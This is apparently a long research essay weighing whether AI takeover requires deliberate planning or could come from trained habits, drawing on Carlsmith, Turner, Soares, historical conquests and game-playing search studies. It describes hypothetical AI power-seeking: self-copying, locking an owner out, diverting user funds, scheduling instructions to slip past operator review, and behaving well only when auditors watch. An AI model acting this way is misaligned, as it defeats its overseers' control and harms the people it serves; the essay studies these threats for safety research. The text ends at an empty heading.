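In a discussion with Alexander, Yudkowsky suggested a way to recognise the deeper kind of competence from behaviour. A blender may be very good at blending apples without having any goal. He described a different blender that spits out oranges, pushes itself off the counter, uses the electrical sockets to burn open the fruit drawer and blends the apples inside. If it did this in several houses, from different starting positions, he would suspect that something in it was steering towards blended apples.

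By that test, any system that could reach world domination from many different starting points would probably count as a planner, whatever was happening inside it. Like Carlsmith's "close enough" standard, the test makes it easier to say that disempowerment needs planning, but makes the claim less informative. The blender example doesn't establish the stronger claim that such a system must compare predicted results when it acts.

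*Two Tales of AI Takeover* reconstructs a version of Yudkowsky's view from his remarks and replies to it. The paper agrees that some mechanism must explain why a capable system keeps producing good outputs, and that the system will sometimes have to consider distant consequences. But it argues that the mechanism could apply a standing rule such as "do what the user asks, within these limits", which yields a different goal for each request. It also argues that even if a system's choices fit a utility function (a consistent scale of how good each outcome is), this doesn't show that the system contains one and steers by it. One can always find some utility function that fits a system's behaviour after the fact.

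A commenter objected that harmlessness looks like a lasting preference about the world, since a harmless system would try to avoid harm in every context. The author replied that a trained concept of harm might only filter the options the system considers, without the system ever representing a harmless world as a goal. The commenter saw little difference between a filter and a preference. There is a difference if the system can recognise harmful options without predicting their effects. But it often has to predict what an option would do to tell whether it is harmful, and then the filter itself involves some deliberation.

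The dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky depends on how separable human abilities are, and each suspected the other of a bias. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two tasks have in common will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make us lump different abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that anything that sees can also hear. So neither could settle the matter from general principles.

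### Problems with the premises

Carlsmith gives examples to support his warning against inferring what machines need for a task from how humans do it. He found it unclear whether GPT-3-like systems plan when they write complex code, or whether the program AlphaStar plans when it plays the strategy game StarCraft, though both tasks might have seemed to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars drive with little understanding of the wider situation around them.

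This caution applies to premise 2, whose evidence comes from human experts. Part of the premise still holds, because training can't fit a response to a cue that never appeared in any form. But we can't learn from research on people how much practice a neural network needs, or how far its responses extend beyond the cases it has seen. Kahneman and Klein also allow for uncertainty in their conditions. They describe poker and warfare as uncertain environments that still have valid cues, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. A struggle for power could have valid cues for the same reason.

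A more serious difficulty is that planners also do worse in unfamiliar situations. The Minecraft program in Yudkowsky's example plans by searching through the predictions of a network that has learned how the game works. He points out that the search may select the very actions that the network wrongly predicts will kill a dragon. A planned takeover would likewise depend on predictions about how billions of people would react to something that has never happened. If lack of practice makes habits unreliable, it also makes those predictions unreliable.

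The argument therefore also depends on the claim that planning copes with novelty better than habit does. This is often true, as it was for the model-based rat, but that rat already knew what had happened to the pellets. A system attempting a takeover might not know the corresponding facts about people.

Premise 1 is probably true of a takeover as a whole. People who think trained competence could be enough maintain that a takeover consists of tasks that training did cover, and whether the premise matters depends on whether they are right.

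Premise 3 assumes that people notice in time. They are likely to notice a system that fights them for control of a power station, but may welcome one that gradually takes over decisions they find tedious. The premise also assumes that an agent with a fixed set of trained responses will make a fixed series of moves. But a trained policy responds to what it observes, including countermeasures, and may respond to them well. For example, developers train agents to cope when a tool is missing or code won't run. People need a countermeasure that the agent's trained responses can't handle, and they may need a new one for each new version.

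Evolution is relevant to premise 4 because it shows that many steps can serve one end without anyone having that end in mind. Yudkowsky explained to Alexander that evolution can more easily produce an animal that dislikes rotten food than one that wants as many descendants as possible and knows how eating rotten food would affect their number. An animal's dislikes and desires work together because selection has kept the combinations that worked. But this took a very large number of generations, in environments where animals with less successful combinations left fewer offspring. Evolution therefore weakens premise 4 only if something comparable has already shaped the AI system's habits, which again depends on what the system practised.

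The direction could also come from different parts of an organisation working together. Carlsmith's 2021 report describes a hypothetical company that automates its chief executive's work with several systems. One proposes plans, while others predict earnings, check that a panel of judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and divide up the work. Together these systems plan, although none of them is individually trying to make the company money. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker called John similarly says that the problem lies in the search for a powerful plan rather than in the AI that makes the decisions. Someone who examined only the component that acts might therefore find only trained habits and miss the planning done elsewhere in the system.

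Finally, even if all four premises are true, they do not fully support the conclusion. They suggest that something must choose the steps by their results, but those results need not include the system's own power. An agent that has to grow a company for five years might compare options every day. It might buy up suppliers because that lowers costs, and persuade officials to relax a rule because the rule delays deliveries. It would be planning throughout and gaining influence with each decision, but it might never evaluate what that influence would allow it to do.

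## The argument that trained competence could be enough

The agent that grows a company for five years plans its purchases and its lobbying but never considers its own influence. Ideas from several writers on AI suggest that such a system might gain a lot of influence with even less planning. These writers were mostly arguing about other things, but their ideas fit together into an argument with three premises.

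1. Gaining power breaks down into tasks that developers train agents to do, such as persuading people, earning money, writing software and managing others.
2. A disposition to gather resources and remove obstacles, once learned on those tasks, carries over to new settings.
3. The steps can join up without a master plan, because each success makes the next step available.

Therefore a system could disempower humanity through habitual competence, with little or no deliberation about power.

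The conclusion is only that this could happen. According to the four-premise argument for planning, every route to disempowerment requires deliberation, so one workable route without it would be a counterexample. But a route that depends on a long run of luck gives people little reason to worry, so the premises of the argument from trained competence need to be fairly likely, not merely possible.

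### Power as a collection of ordinary tasks

Carlsmith lists things an AI system might do in an unintended attempt to gain power. Many of them require the same skills as ordinary work.

| Step towards power | Ordinary work that uses the same skill |
|---|---|
| Getting more computing resources | Renting servers for a growing website |
| Making backup copies of itself | Backing up a company's software |
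| Getting people to do things for it | Assigning jobs to contractors |
| Training new AI systems | Assisting researchers at an AI company |
| Making people rely on it more | Improving a product so that customers keep using it |
| Manipulating politics | Writing messages for an election campaign |

Other items on his list, such as resisting attempts to shut it down, have no obvious counterpart in a normal job. An agent with the skills in the table might still lack the ones it would need most when people turned against it.

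Historical cases partly test the first premise, because small groups have occasionally taken over large states. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatan in April 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 he and his allies had defeated the Aztecs at their capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at a meeting and gave orders through him. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, adds the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to capture the main trading ports of the Indian Ocean and had largely done so by 1513.

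Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, thinks the invaders won these victories partly because experience had made them better at strategy and diplomacy. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa. Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons fully explain the victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left.

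Tradii, in *Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, summarises the historian Matthew Restall's case that Cortés and Pizarro followed a pattern set by dozens of conquistadors before them. They found an interpreter, learned about the country from local people and exploited local rivalries. *Old World Princes And New World Potentates* likewise describes early conquistadors seeking out the highest authorities wherever they went. When Pizarro seized the Inca emperor, he was repeating what Cortés had done in Tenochtitlan a little over a decade earlier.

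Restall also explains why the conquerors came to look like strategic geniuses. Conquistadors wrote to the Crown to ask for titles and land, so they had good reason to present standard practice as their own initiative. Cortés's secretary and chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, then drew on Cortés's letters for a history of the conquest (Restall, 2016, *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero. The Posthumous Faces of Hernando Cortés*). The written record therefore probably exaggerates how much these men worked out for themselves. A model's chain of thought could mislead in the same way if it presented a practised step as a fresh idea.

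Other historians emphasize improvisation more. Hugh Thomas compares the fall of Tenochtitlan with the fall of France in 1940. According to the London Review of Books' *The Conquest of Mexico*, he contrasts the losers' "routine and regulations" with the winners' "suppleness of intelligence". If Thomas is right, the losers were defeated because they relied on habit.

Cortés's response to Pánfilo de Narváez is a good test of these two readings. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* recounts that the governor of Cuba, who resented Cortés's success, sent Narváez with some eighteen ships and nine hundred soldiers to replace him. The usual procedure for dealing with a native state was no use against a larger Spanish army. Cortés left a garrison in Tenochtitlan, marched to the coast, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own force. He later defended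 his disobedience with an old Castilian legal principle, *obedezco pero no cumplo*. Mexico News Daily's *Historian's book strives to better understand Mexico's Spanish invaders* explains that obeying an order could then mean listening to it without necessarily carrying it out.

Surprise attacks and legal formulas were familiar tools to Cortés. But he had to decide whether to leave a captive emperor behind in a hostile city while he went to fight other Spaniards, and it is hard to believe he made that decision without comparing options. It nearly ruined him, because the city was starting to rebel by the time he returned.

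The conquests partly support the first premise, since practised steps seem to have made up much of the work. But the Spanish and Portuguese had practised conquest itself, on a smaller scale. An agent that has only written software and managed contractors has no comparable experience. Kokotajlo accepts that no AI system would have experience of taking over the world, and suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same advantage. It might, but the system would probably need to deliberate, using that intelligence to work out what to do.

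### What carries over from training

The argument that Carlsmith sketches without referring to agents or objectives, in footnote 87 of his 2021 report, would support the second premise. It has four steps:

- The system behaves in a way that promotes a certain type of outcome, X, in a wide range of complex circumstances.
- We should expect this behaviour to generalise to a new circumstance, C.
- In C, seeking power would promote X.
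- So we should expect the system to seek power in C.

Suppose an agent keeps a shop's website running. In training it dealt with thousands of crashes and traffic surges, and nearly always got the site back up. Then the owner decides to close the site, and the agent has a password that would let it lock her out. Locking her out would keep the site running, so the footnote's reasoning predicts the agent will do it.

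Carlsmith says that a lot depends on the second step, though he expects it to be plausible for a system that training has optimised across enough circumstances. The difficulty is that the argument describes the system's behaviour by its results, and different policies can have the same results in training. A "whatever works" policy does anything that keeps the site up. A "repair list" policy restarts crashed programs and adds servers when traffic rises. If we call these policies W and R, it could be true that

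W(s) = R(s) for every training situation s, but W(C) ≠ R(C).

W locks the owner out, while R doesn't act because nothing has crashed and traffic is normal. We can't tell from success in training which of the two the agent has learned.

The footnote's prediction fits W much better than R. But a policy that finds whatever works in any circumstance may well be a planner, as Carlsmith suspects. The case for trained competence depends on something between the two, such as a policy that has learned to recognise and disable threats to the site in general. An agent with that policy could respond to the owner's decision as another threat and lock her out without predicting what would follow.

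Carlsmith also points out that developers penalise power-seeking when they see it, as well as rewarding a system for producing X, and he thinks this weakens the case for expecting power-seeking in C. How much depends on whether those penalties also remove the kinds of power-seeking that developers don't see. An agent punished in training for changing passwords might learn not to interfere with the owner's control, or it might leave her password alone but keep postponing her request to close the site.

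Carlsmith describes two experiments that give some idea of what training can instil. One is a version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game in which the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, and the hiders responded by locking all the boxes and ramps before the seekers could reach them. This is the sort of blanket response the second premise requires. But the hiders were playing in the environment they had trained in, so the game doesn't show that the response would carry over to a new one.

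In an older experiment, Ackley and Littman evolved simulated creatures in a world where trees hid them from predators. Carlsmith, relying on a secondary account, reports that the creatures became so attached to trees that they starved after reproductive age rather than leave them. The attraction persisted after it had stopped helping the creatures survive. A disposition to gather resources might also persist in an AI without helping it gain power over people.

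The AI researcher Alex Turner explains how an agent could come to seek power for its own sake. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some power, such as money or computing resources. Training will reward the agent each time it completes a task this way, which may strengthen a tendency to gain power as well as the ability to do the task. Turner compares this with sycophancy, some chatbots' habit of flattering users or agreeing with them. He hypothesizes that people rated agreeable answers highly and that training strengthened whatever produced them.

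Turner describes a weak and a strong case. In the weak case, the agent reserves slightly more computing power than it needs, negotiates too aggressively and moves a little of the user's money into its own Bitcoin wallet. He regards this as annoying and wasteful but not dangerous. Apart from the Bitcoin transfers, each decision could pass for an innocent mistake, and the tendency would show up only as a statistical bias over many decisions. The data-processing agent that keeps reserving spare machines would be an example.

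In the strong case, the agent copies itself to another group of computers "just in case" something happens to the original. In its chain of thought, it might explain that its current setup could be interrupted and that a spare copy would help it serve the user. Turner calls this motivated reasoning and thinks the agent might even believe it. The agent could care about people, have no long-term plan against them, and still take more and more power for their supposed benefit.

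The strong case is harder to classify than the weak one. The agent deliberated about copying itself if it did so because it predicted that an interruption would delay the user's work, but not if training had already fixed the choice and the explanation came afterwards. A developer could test this by telling the agent that the operator already keeps a backup and will restore it within seconds. An agent that was reasoning about interruptions would no longer need a copy, while an agent with the tendency Turner describes would probably make one anyway.

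Ordinary supervision might not prevent the tendency. Turner notes that an agent gaining power temporarily for a task and an agent gaining it for itself may take the same actions, so rewarding those actions could strengthen either motive. But his argument also depends on whether training penalises agents for holding resources they are not using. If every unused server lowers the agent's score, training will favour an agent that returns servers when it has finished. The tendency is most likely where extra resources often help and holding them carries no penalty.

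He expects agents to seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that don't seem to be part of a larger plan. That would support the second premise, but it doesn't explain how scattered gains in power could together lead to catastrophe.

### How the steps could join up

Suppose an agent sells software for its operator and has learned to spend spare money from sales on contractors. With more contractors, it can bid for bigger contracts, and it wins some from government departments. Officials there find its work useful and start asking it for advice. Each success puts the agent in a situation that calls for another practised response, so it need not have foreseen that selling software would lead to advising a government.

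Other people's plans can also supply the direction. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall stresses that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards had a secondary role. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors made the final assault on Tenochtitlan. The allies fought for their own reasons, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them and ruled them too.

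Kokotajlo imagines something similar with AI. One group of people with AI advisers defeats its rivals, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers. For much of that story, the people supply the ambition and the AI systems need only give good advice. The advisers' rise to power is different, because the Spaniards chose to turn on their allies. An AI adviser without that intention could become a ruler only if people kept handing decisions to it.

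In an essay written in January 2023 and published about three years later, Elias Schmied argues that even human long-range planning is less like planning than it seems. He says many researchers assume that reflexes develop into rules of thumb and then into a general ability to plan. Schmied thinks people instead copy a collection of separate behaviours from those around them, and that different situations trigger different ones.

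The AI researcher Steven Byrnes had described someone ordering a cake well in advance as a case of the brain planning with its model of the world. Schmied replies that the person has probably just learned from others that one can order food ahead. He doubts that a brain could learn this from reward alone, because the cake arrives a week after the order. Similarly, he argues that many teenagers near the end of school look at colleges because that is what people their age do. He thinks even start-up founders, who seem much more strategic, have taken on a social role that includes talking about goals and working long hours. In his account, these behaviours look goal-directed because people copied the ones that had made others successful.

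If Schmied is right, that matters for language models, because they learn from an enormous amount of text about what founders, officials and generals do. A model might learn the routine for building an organisation much as a young founder does. This also partly answers the objection that no AI system can practise taking power. Pizarro hadn't conquered an empire before either, but he had Cortés's example, and a language model has probably been trained on accounts of both conquests.

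Schmied's evidence is mostly his own introspection, and he says he barely knows the relevant fields. People may compare options too quickly to notice by introspection, as Klein's firefighters may have done. Schmied's theory also has trouble with the details of a plan. The custom of ordering ahead doesn't cover what to do when the bakery is closed on the day of the party. The customer has to notice that her usual order won't work and choose another day, probably by thinking about what would happen. Schmied accepts that some people do some reasoning backwards from their goals, and even a little may be enough to rescue a learned routine when it breaks down.

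Participants in a 2026 exchange on the forum LessWrong discussed whether an AI takeover would need a single strategy. One had heard that people can recognise chess programs by how quickly they change plans. Human players tend to stick with a couple of lines of attack, whereas a program's successive moves may seem to serve different goals. The participant guessed that a takeover would look similar. Human armies need a simple strategy that everyone can coordinate around, such as invading northern France, but an AI system might pursue a thousand plans at once. Another participant imagined a strong system with a separate plan for each country and a different false identity for each politician it was helping.

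Both pictures still involve planning. A thousand plans require more deliberation than one, and a chess program may change course because it has just compared its options again. The exchange does suggest that investigators shouldn't expect to find a single overall plan. A reply passed on in the same discussion better supports the case for habit. It held that agents built on language models are particularly weak at planning over even moderate periods. The first systems able to endanger humanity might therefore plan less than people would in their position. That is a guess about which abilities will improve first, and it doesn't show that such systems would succeed.

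### A deception without a deceptive thought

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a story, "Deep Deceptiveness", about an AI system whose developers have trained it not to deceive them. It has learned to stop any line of thought that looks like the start of a deception. The system is designing a microbe with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a human-run laboratory.

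The trouble starts when the system prepares an unusually long set of instructions. It checks them by simplifying the proposal and looking for flaws in the simple version, a method that training has recently rewarded. Longer instructions have led to longer delays, and the system extrapolates from this to estimate more than a 1 per cent chance that this set will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

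The delays happen because human operators read long instructions before approving them. The system can't consider this, since thinking about how to avoid review would count as the start of a deception. In one line of reasoning, it finds that novel instructions also cause delays, and that the delays depend somehow on the operators. It stops there because its next thoughts would be forbidden.

Another part of the system detects the interruption and responds with a second general method, which is to translate a hard problem into an abstract form and solve it there. It turns the situation into a network of points and weighted connections, where some points stand for operators and the weights on their connections represent how carefully each one tends to check. A brute-force search then finds an answer, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long instructions after a dozen or so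 much smaller requests. The ban on deceptive thoughts doesn't stop this, because training never applied it to abstract networks.

Soares concludes that deceptiveness isn't a property of individual thoughts. Avoiding the operators' scrutiny would help the system with its task, and a system good at finding helpful facts may find this one by a route its developers didn't block. He calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to think quite this way.

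In parts of the story, the system does act from habit. It simplifies proposals because that has worked recently, and when it gets stuck on a problem, it tries another angle because that often helps. Neither method has anything to do with deceiving people, and developers couldn't train them away without making the system much less capable.

But the step that gets the instructions past the operators is a search, so the system deliberates by the standard used for rats and levers. It generates possible schedules, uses a model to predict the delay from each and picks a good one. If the most careful operator moved from Monday to Tuesday and the system updated its network, the search would pick a different day before the system had tried it, whereas a stored habit of sending long requests on Tuesdays would not change until it had failed.

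The system doesn't describe its plan as a way of escaping human control. Its network contains the operators and their tendency to check, so in a limited sense it represents the effect of avoiding them. But it doesn't represent them as people with authority over it, and it has no general account of what would follow from escaping that authority. The story is therefore an example of planning without strategic vocabulary, and a search of the system's thoughts for words such as "deceive" or "oversight" would find nothing.

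Mark Xu, a researcher who commented on a draft, thought the story was about a system failing to understand the consequences of its actions. Soares disagreed. He said the problem was that the system did not care about reporting its reasoning, and that it is difficult to make an AI system care about this. On either view, the system gets around its operators without setting out to weaken them.

One could rewrite Soares's story without the search. Suppose that over hundreds of batches the system happened to send some long instructions after several short ones, and these came back sooner. Training would then strengthen the habit, and the system would get past the operators without modelling them. But this version needs hundreds of batches, and Soares stipulates that the situation never came up in training. He needed a search to get his system through a situation it hadn't practised, as we would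 expect if the argument for planning is right.

### Objections to the argument

Nobody needs to have planned the whole sequence of steps in the case of the agent that sells software. Customers and officials create each new opportunity, and the agent responds to it. The case is therefore a counterexample for anyone who could object that joining the steps is itself planning, whoever or whatever does it.

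The objection is stronger when a step makes things worse before it makes them better. Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't retreat. This was useful only because of what he intended to do next, and a commander who responded to each situation in the usual way would have kept them. A trained habit can include a sacrifice if training rewarded what came after it, as when an agent learns to spend money on tests that prevent later failures. But the software agent has no habit that would make it turn down a profitable contract in order to seem harmless to a suspicious government. Without planning, it can take only steps that resemble something rewarded in training. It could gain a great deal of influence this way, but nobody has shown that it could go on to disempower people. The final steps, which people have the most reason to resist, are also the least like ordinary work.

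A related objection is that a power-seeking agent acting from habit can't wait or conceal what it does, so people would catch it early. Suppose an agent takes 50 improper steps and people have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The chance that they notice none is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so people would very probably notice an agent that made no effort to hide.

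However, concealment doesn't always require a plan. Carlsmith mentions a system that was trained with human feedback to grasp objects, but learned to move its hand so that it only looked to the human as if it were grasping them. The system needn't have known that it was misleading anyone, since training rewarded what looked right. Similarly, if training punished an agent for taking extra servers, but only when an auditor was present, the agent might learn to take them only when no auditor was around.

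These habits would work against the kinds of checks the agent met in training, but a new kind of audit, such as comparing server bills with the work done, could expose an agent that had learned to behave well only around auditors. A planner that learned of the new audit could prepare for it. It could also wait years for an opportunity that had never come up before, which a habitual agent is unlikely to do. People facing a habitual agent therefore have a better chance of detecting it early, but this helps only if they act on what they find, and they may not if the agent is making them money.

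Carlsmith allows that training might also instil habits of not considering power-seeking plans at all. His example is a system that manages an electrical grid and wrongly favours one town over another. It might plan cleverly to send electricity to the favoured town and still never consider plans that involve gaining power. Training will presumably penalise power-seeking that developers can see, and perhaps thoughts about it too.

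Carlsmith calls it "a delicate dance" for a planner to keep overlooking how useful power would be. Ben Garfinkel suggested to him a comparison with murder, which most people rarely consider committing. Carlsmith replies that murder hardly ever serves their aims anyway, because they value other people's lives and face many other constraints, so they lose little by not considering it. He expects people would consider it more often in a violent and lawless place where it regularly served their aims.

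This reply works better for planners than for habitual agents. An agent that acts from habit doesn't look for useful plans, so it doesn't have to keep passing them over. If training has made it averse enough to copying itself or locking people out, there may be nothing to counteract that aversion. People who fear trained competence should therefore take trained avoidance more seriously than people who fear planning do.

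But avoidance is also a trained habit, and it may fail when the cues change. In Soares's story, it fails as soon as the system rewrites its problem as an abstract network. It could also fail in a much more ordinary way. Developers can easily recognise when an agent copies itself to an outside computer, and can train it not to. But they may see nothing wrong when it rents one more server than it needs, and may even reward it for finishing the job early. The same training could then leave the agent averse to obvious power-seeking but in the habit of gaining power in ways that look like good work.

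## Game-playing programs with and without search

Researchers can test how much a game-playing program relies on planning, though nobody can rerun a real struggle for power without the planning. They let the program search ahead before each move, then switch the search off and see how much worse it plays.

### How a network and a search work together

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without any human games. Its neural network takes the board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The move probabilities are a policy, and a program could play the most probable move every time.

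AlphaGo Zero instead uses the network to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game in a series of simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose moves A and B both have an average result of 0.5, the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the search has tried A five times and B once. If the constant of proportionality is 1, A scores 0.5 + 0.6/6 = 0.6 and B scores 0.5 + 0.3/2 = 0.65, so the search tries B next. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages for the moves that led there. The program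 then chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.

The program deliberates, but it depends on trained responses throughout, because the network proposes moves to explore and scores the resulting positions.

The search also trains the network. The search usually chooses much better moves than the network first suggests, so the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring its suggestions closer to the search's choices. In one training run, the search used 1,600 simulations for each move, and the network gradually learned to suggest similar moves without running any simulations.

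### What programs can do without search

Silver and colleagues gave the full program five seconds per move and measured an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players, and by the usual formula a player who is *d* points behind wins a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the games. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. Yet it was only 89 points behind the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015, and that version did search. The formula gives the network nearly four wins in ten against it.

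Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He varied the search from 1 position, which is no search at all, to 512. On a 9×9 board, ten times more computing in training replaced about fifteen times more during play, and this held down to a search of 1 position.

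If every position costs the same to evaluate, this means that 100 times more training replaces a search of 15 × 15 = 225 positions. In general, replacing a search of S positions takes

10^(log S / log 15)

times more training, or about 200 times more for a search of 512 positions.

Whether it is worth replacing search with training depends on how often the program will play. Suppose that training takes a million units of computing and evaluating a position takes one. Training 100 times longer takes an extra 99 million units and saves 224 on each move, so it reduces total computing only after about 442,000 moves. Jones explains that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. Replacing search with training is therefore a poor choice for a situation that will arise only once, such as a takeover, even if a developer could somehow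 provide the training.

Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a small game that another program can already play perfectly, and his networks learned from games played with search. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grew with training in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. The effect of training therefore seems less specific to Hex, but their finding doesn't show how much search the training would replace in those games.

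Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess program that plays without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to reproduce about 15 billion of these estimates. During play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and the program picks the move with the highest estimate, without any code for working out how the opponent might reply.

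The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. Although most of the positions were new to the network, they weren't novel in the sense used here, because its trained responses still worked. It did less well in a tournament against other programs, where it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

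Ruoss and colleagues also entered DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, which both learn in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero.

| Program | Game | Rating of the policy alone | Rating with search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

The differences aren't strictly comparable, since the Go program had five seconds per move and the chess programs had 400 simulations. Even a very short search seems to help. AlphaZero and Leela had ratings of 1,992 and 2,418 when they instead looked one move ahead, using their networks to evaluate the position after each legal move.

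A flaw in the transformer's play bears on whether a long campaign needs a plan. When it was winning easily, many moves had almost the same estimate, and the program had no memory of its earlier moves. It could start on one way of winning, then switch to another without finishing either, and it sometimes drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish. If the five best moves all had estimates above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. Its results against people therefore include some help from search, in the positions where it needed to stick to one course of action.

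Later networks have improved on this one, but mostly by learning from the same kind of teacher. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), the strongest chess network that plays without search comes from the Leela project and learned to imitate the results of a tree search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski trained it further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The extra training helped with puzzles where the network had already ranked the right move second or third, but not with those where it had given the right move a probability below about 5 per cent. The training run was short, so this result doesn't show that a network can never discover such moves without search.

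Miłosz and colleagues also avoid the word "grandmaster", which Ruoss and colleagues used. Researchers in this line of work have tested their networks against people only in fast online games, never at the slower speeds of serious tournaments.

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019 without using tree search. It learned from human games and from matches against other versions of itself, whereas the chess networks learned from programs that search. AlphaStar is therefore better evidence that training can produce strategic skill without a built-in search.

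In the board game Diplomacy, players compete for control of Europe by forming and breaking alliances. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray et al., 2020) describes a program that adds a short search to a network trained to imitate human players. The program played at a human level in the version where players can't exchange messages. An agent gaining influence in the real world might work similarly, choosing most of its moves by imitation and improving on them with a little deliberation.

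### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

A program may still look ahead to some extent after the search in its code is switched off, because its network may have learned to do so internally. This would be tacit planning if the network also compared options.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's policy network, which chooses a move in a single forward pass, looks ahead. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook then checkmates. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the later rook move.

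The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the changed position. When they did this for the square where the player's second move would end, the average effect was large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the changed square and the destination of the first move, the most sensitive other square had an average effect that would lower it only to about 37 per cent.

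Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read the player's next move from the network's internal activity. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same method on an untrained network.

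This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. It does not show deliberation, because Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose difficult puzzles, and the network may look ahead much less in ordinary positions.

In a follow-up study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that looking ahead doesn't always determine the same network's move. They worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, and in 97 per cent of them the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the move it chose.

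Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet, safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues altered its internal activity to weaken the preference for safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A learned preference had evidently been overriding what the network found by looking ahead. Carlsmith's list of prerequisites distinguishes being able to plan from acting on a plan, and this small network shows that a system can do the first without the second within a single forward pass.

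Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to full deliberation in an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Like the model-free agents that rely on stored values, this agent learned from reward alone and had no built-in model of the game. But the researchers could read from its internal activity which squares it would step on and where it would push each box.

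These predictions formed routes, which changed as the agent computed. In some puzzles, the agent first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps before acting, its internal routes became more accurate. It began to benefit from such pauses at about the point in training when the routes became readable.

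Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes guided the agent's actions by building puzzles with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then edited its internal activity to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. After these edits, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent, depending on the layer edited. Random edits of similar size succeeded in no more than about a third of cases on average.

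The evidence that the agent evaluates its routes comes mainly from examples, but combined with the evidence from the edits, it makes a strong case for tacit planning. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 3,055 without search may therefore reflect some internal look-ahead, so it doesn't measure what habit can do alone. The same is true of AlphaStar's success. People who think trained competence could be enough can cite these programs as proof that a powerful system needs no explicit search, but not that it needs no deliberation.

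### Superhuman programs in unfamiliar positions

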